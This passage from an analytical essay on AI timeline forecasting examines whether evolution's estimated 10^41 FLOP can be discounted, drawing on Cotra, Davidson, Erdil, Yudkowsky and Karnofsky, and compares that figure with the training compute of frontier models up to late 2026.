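Hobbhahn's 3% lowers the probability that 10^41 FLOP is the relevant figure, but does not discount the figure itself. If the seven percentage points moved to hypotheses centred seven orders of magnitude lower, the average exponent in the forecast would fall by 0.07 × 7, or about half an order.

Hobbhahn's median date for having enough computation to train transformative AI was 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052. But he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller AI model, and these assumptions probably mattered far more than the evolution anchor. In his personal view, separate from the forecasting model, he raised the weight on evolution slightly, to 5%.

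### Davidson's 10^36 FLOP

Another figure looks like a discount of five orders of magnitude. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where Cotra worked, published Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson's median estimate was that training an AI to do essentially all of these tasks as well as a professional would take 10^36 FLOP, using 2020 algorithms.

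Davidson's figure of 10^36 rests mainly on assumptions about neural networks, such as how large they must be and how much data they need, and was not reached by applying a discount to evolution. His model uses the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra's forecast, which gives evolution a weight of only 10%. We can roughly check how much evolution affects the median by ordering Cotra's hypotheses from the least computation to the most and ignoring their overlaps. The first three add up to 35%, so the median falls halfway through the fourth, a network trained on tasks of hours to days. If we drop the evolution anchor and rescale the other weights, the median is still within that hypothesis, a third of the way through.

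Davidson's discount, like Cotra's figures, assumes 2020 algorithms. Davidson treats better algorithms as increasing "effective compute". If software improves tenfold, a training run that would have needed 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods needs 10^35. He thought algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly once a year, which would add about three orders of magnitude to any discount in a decade. A discount based on 2020 algorithms is therefore weak evidence of how efficient engineered search can eventually become.

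### Corrections in the other direction

Some critics think the starting total is too low, which would leave engineers with more to save or, if they need the missing parts too, a smaller discount from 10^41. The cost of simulating an environment is one candidate, with estimates that run from negligible to 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, avoided the question of what to simulate by starting from energy, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe:

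1. Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of empty space, it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth's energy could therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.
3. Erdil then made four reductions. An operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders), real systems fall short of the limit (four to five), most of the energy does not go into evolution (two to three), and Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin (two).
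4. This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

The four reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so the method supports estimates from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rates at which the human brain and the human body turn energy into computation. That gave 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's total. They regard these as upper limits because most living things probably process information less efficiently than humans do. But they admit that it is unclear which natural processes count as information processing. The energy budget also does not cover simulating a process on a computer, which can take more energy than the process itself.

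Luck could add more, since Earth may be one of very few planets where intelligence evolves. Erdil estimated that this adds at most about six orders of magnitude, even though in the model Erdil used, by the economist Robin Hanson, only about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands into space.

The adjustment is smaller than 20 orders of magnitude because running one search for longer raises the chance of success much more than running many short ones. If evolution has to pass n very unlikely steps in sequence, its chance of finishing in time T grows roughly as T^n, as long as that chance is small. With six steps, Hanson's central estimate, a search would have to run 10^(20/6), or about 2,200, times as long to make up for odds of one in 10^20. With three steps, it would have to run about five million times as long.

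Erdil also gave an argument for making no adjustment. If the hard steps are evenly spaced, the last one happened about 300 million years ago, whereas he thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the past 10 million years. In that case, luck played no part during those 10 million years. But anyone who accepts this argument should also question the 10^41 FLOP figure, which covers a period 60 times as long. The shorter period also leaves out the earlier evolution of eyes, nerves and basic brain structures.

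### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's answer

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021, in an imagined dialogue with its defenders. He argued that researchers who invent a program use computation so differently from natural selection that comparing the amounts is pointless. Similarly, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

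He also thought that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm, which can't be predicted from existing ones. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined a Victorian scientist predicting the first spaceship by working out when ships would grow to the size of the Moon. Yudkowsky expected new algorithms to arrive sooner and need far less computation than the anchors suggest. Jennifer Lin also thought a new approach might be necessary, but could imagine the breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years. Carl Shulman, the co-author of the 2012 paper, thinks researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after they get it. If Shulman is right, new kinds of algorithm are less of a problem for forecasts based on computation.

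Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method but still found it useful. He argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that its purpose is to limit the range of reasonable answers. He reasoned that once people can afford to build transformative AI by some crude method, they will probably have built it that way or found a method that needs less computation. On this reading, evolution's total computation is a soft upper limit, and new algorithms are a reason to expect the true requirement to be lower.

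In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky agreed that it was reasonable to reject evolution's computation as a median, but not that it was irrelevant, because he saw good reason to think people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He answered the comparison with electricity by saying he would also have wanted a forecast based on power if AI had reliably improved as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses.

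An upper limit holds only if the crude method would work. Yudkowsky doubted that enlarging the language models of the time would produce human-level intelligence at any scale researchers were considering. This is a stronger objection to the hypotheses about neural networks than to the evolution anchor, because natural selection did produce human intelligence. A computer rerun of evolution could still fail if it left out something important, such as a rich enough environment. A participant in the online discussion of Karnofsky's reply accepted that a sufficiently detailed rerun would set an upper limit, but considered the limit too high, and the necessary detail too uncertain, to affect anyone's forecast.

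### Can an upper limit become a median?

Another participant in that discussion proposed a simple way to get from a limit to a forecast. Suppose we believe that 10^43 FLOP would be enough and 10^23 would not, and know nothing else. We could then spread our probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between them, with 5% for each:

probability that 10^x FLOP is enough = (x − 23) / (43 − 23)

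This puts the median at 10^33 FLOP. The people in this debate used 10^43 for evolution's total, a hundred times the figure in Cotra's report. With her 10^41, the median falls to 10^32, a discount of nine orders of magnitude. The lower limit of 10^23 was about the amount of compute used to train AlphaStar. That training cost only about $1 million, so Cotra reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model.

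The commenter defended the even spread as a starting point, to be replaced once better evidence is available. They noted that in the study of algorithms, discovering a very slow solution often shows that a problem is solvable, and later improvements that cut the number of operations required from 10^40 to 10^30 seem routine. The running time of one algorithm is often a useful clue to that of a very different one.

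A critic found this implausible. Engineers often make an algorithm ten times as efficient by improving it, but a factor of 10^10 usually requires a different kind of algorithm, whose needs can't be inferred with much confidence from those of the original. If evolution's total had been 10^70 instead of 10^43, the critic saw no reason to change the estimate of whether another method would work with 10^30. The critic also asked whether the rule applied to spacecraft. If a fuel with Y times the energy density would make interstellar travel possible, is there a 50% chance that √Y times would be enough?

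A third participant imagined a worldwide ban on AI experiments using more than ten times the computation of the largest so far. If someone then proved that 100 times as much as the largest was enough for human-level AI, the participant argued, people should expect it sooner than they had before the proof, despite the ban, because a decade of research could well reduce the requirement tenfold. The critic agreed that tenfold savings were common, and for that reason thought the example was weak evidence about a gap of ten or twenty orders of magnitude.

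The even spread is sensible when there is nothing else to go on, but its median depends heavily on the limits. If 10^27 FLOP were not enough, the median would rise from 10^32 to 10^34. If the 10^60 of the molecular estimate replaced Cotra's total, the median would rise to 10^41.5, leaving no discount from 10^41. The even spread also rules out any requirement above the upper limit, and including Cotra's 10% chance of such a requirement raises the median from 10^32 to 10^33. The resulting discount of about nine orders of magnitude reflects how far apart the limits are, not evidence about gradients, populations or anything else that would make engineers more efficient than evolution.

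### Why the savings cannot simply be multiplied

A forecaster could instead estimate each advantage separately and multiply the results. This is risky because several advantages save the same computation. Take a species with a billion members, and three savings from earlier in the comparison between evolution and engineering:

| Saving, estimated on its own | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
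| A population of a million instead of a billion | 450 | 2.7 |
| Testing ten animals of each type instead of 40,000, because the tests are less noisy | 4,000 | 3.6 |
| A gradient instead of about a million random variants | 22,000 | 4.3 |
| All three multiplied | 4 × 10^10 | 10.6 |

The product of the three estimates, 4 × 10^10, is larger than the number of animals. Dividing a billion trials per generation by it leaves a fortieth of a trial, but calculating one gradient takes as much work as three trials. Each gradient step would therefore have to achieve as much as 120 generations of natural selection, and nothing in the three estimates supports that.

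The first and third savings can be combined, because the first reduces the population to a million and the experiment behind the third compared gradient descent with a population of about that size. Their product is about 10^7, which leaves roughly 100 trials per generation. That matches the experiment, where a gradient step took the equivalent of 48 trials, once we allow for a smaller population adapting about half as fast.

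The second saving counts animals that the other two have already removed, because gradient descent trains only one network. The evolutionary algorithm in the experiment also had a precise score for every variant, so the factor of 22,000 includes no penalty for noisy tests.

A clear objective has another benefit that does not overlap in this way. Selecting only for cognition could reduce the number of generations 10- to 100-fold, which would raise the total saving from seven orders of magnitude to eight or nine, unless a misleading objective cancelled the gain. A forecaster who multiplied all three factors would therefore have overstated the saving by one and a half to three and a half orders.

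The overlap is worse for a small population. Human ancestors had an effective population of about 10,000, so there was no surplus to cut. Replacing 10,000 trials with a gradient step that takes the equivalent of 48 trials saves a factor of about 200, unless each step achieves more than a generation did. The factor of 22,000 came from an experiment with a million variants to replace, so it does not apply unchanged to a lineage that never had that many.

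## What do the AI systems built so far show about the gap?

The forecasters had to guess the discount because nobody had built a system with abilities close to a human's. By late 2026, developers had built systems that match or beat experts at some intellectual work, and outside researchers had estimated how much computation many of them took to train. Training the largest took about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. That figure needs several corrections before it is good evidence about engineered search.

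### The largest training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 14.3 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and newer models have probably used more compute, but their developers rarely publish the figures.

The training compute of newer models can be estimated from the number of GPUs used or from the growth trend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). If each GPU did 10^15 useful operations per second for three months, the run took about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of frontier language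 models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Continuing that trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

Data centre size also limits how much compute a training run can use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts OpenAI's Texas site at the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s, Nvidia chips that each peak at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of peak, a typical rate for training, the whole site could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. So an estimate of 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of five.

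The gap means little unless we also say what the model can do. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, 18 orders of magnitude below the anchor, but it could not reliably solve simple word problems such as adding up chickens, ducks and geese. The gap has since shrunk by four orders of magnitude because developers used more computation to get better models.

### What the models can do

In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems. AI systems have also proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In science, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from mid-2026, answers 75% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology.

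The AI systems built so far have uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Astra had the highest mathematics score so far, at 170, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

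Ordinary work is harder to score than an exam. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which the institute gave six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models met the standard the institute expects of employees. AI systems are further behind in physical skills, and no robot can move through trees like a squirrel.

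People therefore disagree about whether these systems have reached human level. Brockman expects most people's threshold for artificial general intelligence to fall at Astra, the model before it or the one after.

### Counting the experiments

Cotra's total includes every animal that died without offspring, so a fair comparison should also include the developers' failures. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company has to test its methods in smaller experiments before committing to a long, expensive training run. These experiments can use more computation than training the final model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less computation than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5's development probably used more in total.

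Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes a rough estimate possible. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million during 2025, which averages about 900,000 if growth was steady. Roughly half went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. At 40% of peak, the research half did:

900,000 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

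That is ten times the computation used to train Grok 4, so counting a year of a leading company's experiments reduces the gap by about one order of magnitude.

Epoch AI listed 33 models up to mid-2025 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, with numerical estimates for 25 of them. Those estimates add up to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and Grok 3 accounts for more than a third. Earlier models add little to this total, because each generation used so much more compute than the last.

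We can also put an upper limit on all the computation the field has ever done. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which implies a total of 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. World capacity grew about 2.6-fold over the following year, to at most 44 million. Running all of it at 40% of peak for a year would take 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Adding the much smaller capacity of earlier years would less than double that. The upper limit is therefore about 10^30 FLOP, and much of that computation served users rather than the search for better designs. Including the thinking of AI researchers, estimated earlier at no more than about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would barely change the limit.

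| What counts as the search | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 |
| Three months of the whole Abilene site | 3 × 10^27 | 13.5 |
| OpenAI's research and training in 2025 | 5 × 10^27 | 13.3 |
| Everything AI chips have ever done (ceiling) | 10^30 | 11 |

### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

The computation needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve, and Cotra badly underestimated how fast. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reviewed her forecast using a report card by John Crox and data from Epoch. Cotra had been roughly right about how much companies would spend on computing and how much computing power that money would buy. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was 3.0.

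Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score but had no transformative model to measure their progress against. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, and that progress at the frontier was faster.

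Compounded over the six years from 2020 to 2026, a gain of 1.3 times a year makes training about five times as efficient (0.7 orders of magnitude), while a gain of three times a year makes it 729 times as efficient (2.9 orders). When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the projected date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor based on a neural network trained on tasks of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. He also thinks no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has arrived. The main change of 2024 was letting models reason for longer before answering, which he considers too small to count. But he credits Yudkowsky with the broader point that AI could come sooner than the 2050s, through either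 deep learning or something new.

### Why one estimate is 3 and another is 13

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

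The computation needed to run a trained model can fall while the computation used to train it rises. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training. If a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as many tokens to compensate, running the model takes half as much computation per token, but training it takes twice as much.

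Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes its result as a gain of about threefold a year. That happens to match the threefold figure for training, but it measures how efficiently models run.

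The discount depends on training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a finding by Ho and colleagues that the pre-training compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes later stages of training, is 16- to 60-fold a year. This higher figure measures how quickly developers can catch up with an ability others have already reached. They can do so partly by distilling a stronger model, whose own training is not counted in the total.

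A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The post cautions that the evidence is poor. Few companies publish their training compute, benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over long periods, and published estimates have error bars stretching from 1.1 to 300.

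The source of the improvement is also unclear. The post attributes much of it to better data, including text written by other models. Another part may come from a few inventions that help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If that is right, some of the measured progress came from using old ideas on a larger scale, and progress would have been much smaller if computing budgets had stayed the same.

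### A discount that changes each year

Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP already reflects the algorithms of 2025, so we can't add past algorithmic progress to the gap of 14 orders of magnitude. Future progress will widen the gap for abilities that models already have, by half an order of magnitude a year if the compute needed falls threefold annually and by one order if it falls tenfold. The compute needed for a model like the best of 2026 would fall from 10^27 FLOP to the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime in about six years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either rate can last that long.

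The computation used in the largest training run is growing fivefold a year, which brings it 0.7 orders of magnitude closer to the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP each year. If that growth continued, it would reach the anchor in about 20 years. Developers are choosing to use the extra computation to build more capable systems, so the shrinking gap does not mean that their methods are getting worse.

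### How much could the missing abilities add?

Evolution produced people, who can do a whole job and climb a tree, so part of the gap reflects the easier target that AI systems have reached so far. One way to estimate how large a part is to use Davidson's figure of 10^36 FLOP for an AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, which assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, six years of progress would lower that figure to about 10^33 FLOP. At ten times a year, it would fall to 10^30.

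These requirements are three to six orders of magnitude above today's largest runs and would narrow the gap from 14 orders of magnitude to between 8 and 11. Davidson's figure doesn't cover physical skills. If Crox's date of 2030 is right, less additional compute is needed, because four more years of fivefold annual growth would bring the largest run to only about 6 × 10^29 FLOP.

These models also surpass people in some ways. No person knows as much law, chemistry and programming as one of them, and very few can do mathematics as well. A model with only one person's range of knowledge and skills might take less computation to train, though nobody has measured how much less.

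### Do these systems show that intelligence is easy to find?

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still deny that engineered search is 14 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution. The models learned from human text, and they needed far more words than a child hears, so they seem to learn less from each example than people do. On this view, training them is an inefficient way to copy intelligence and provides little evidence about what it takes to find intelligence without copying it.

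The total already includes the computation spent on the extra tokens, which weakens the objection that AI systems need too many examples to learn. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 1,000 times Cotra's figure for one human lifetime, but it is still 14 orders of magnitude below the estimate for natural selection. If developers learn to train on fewer examples, the gap will grow. Inefficient learning is a more serious problem where examples are scarce, as in robotics, or where a job requires learning from a few weeks of experience.

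The objection about human knowledge is stronger. The models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they are doing more than copying. But they started from mathematics that people had written down, and we can't tell from any training run how much of the earlier computation should therefore count toward theirs.

Today's AI systems support the claim that engineers could use a different method to reach abilities similar to those evolution produced, though that method starts from human data and the abilities still fall short of a person's in some respects. They provide almost no evidence for the separate claim that engineers could rerun evolution with far less computation. Nobody has evolved a mind with anything like these systems' abilities from simple creatures in a simulated world, so the computation needed for a rerun is still estimated from biology and small experiments.
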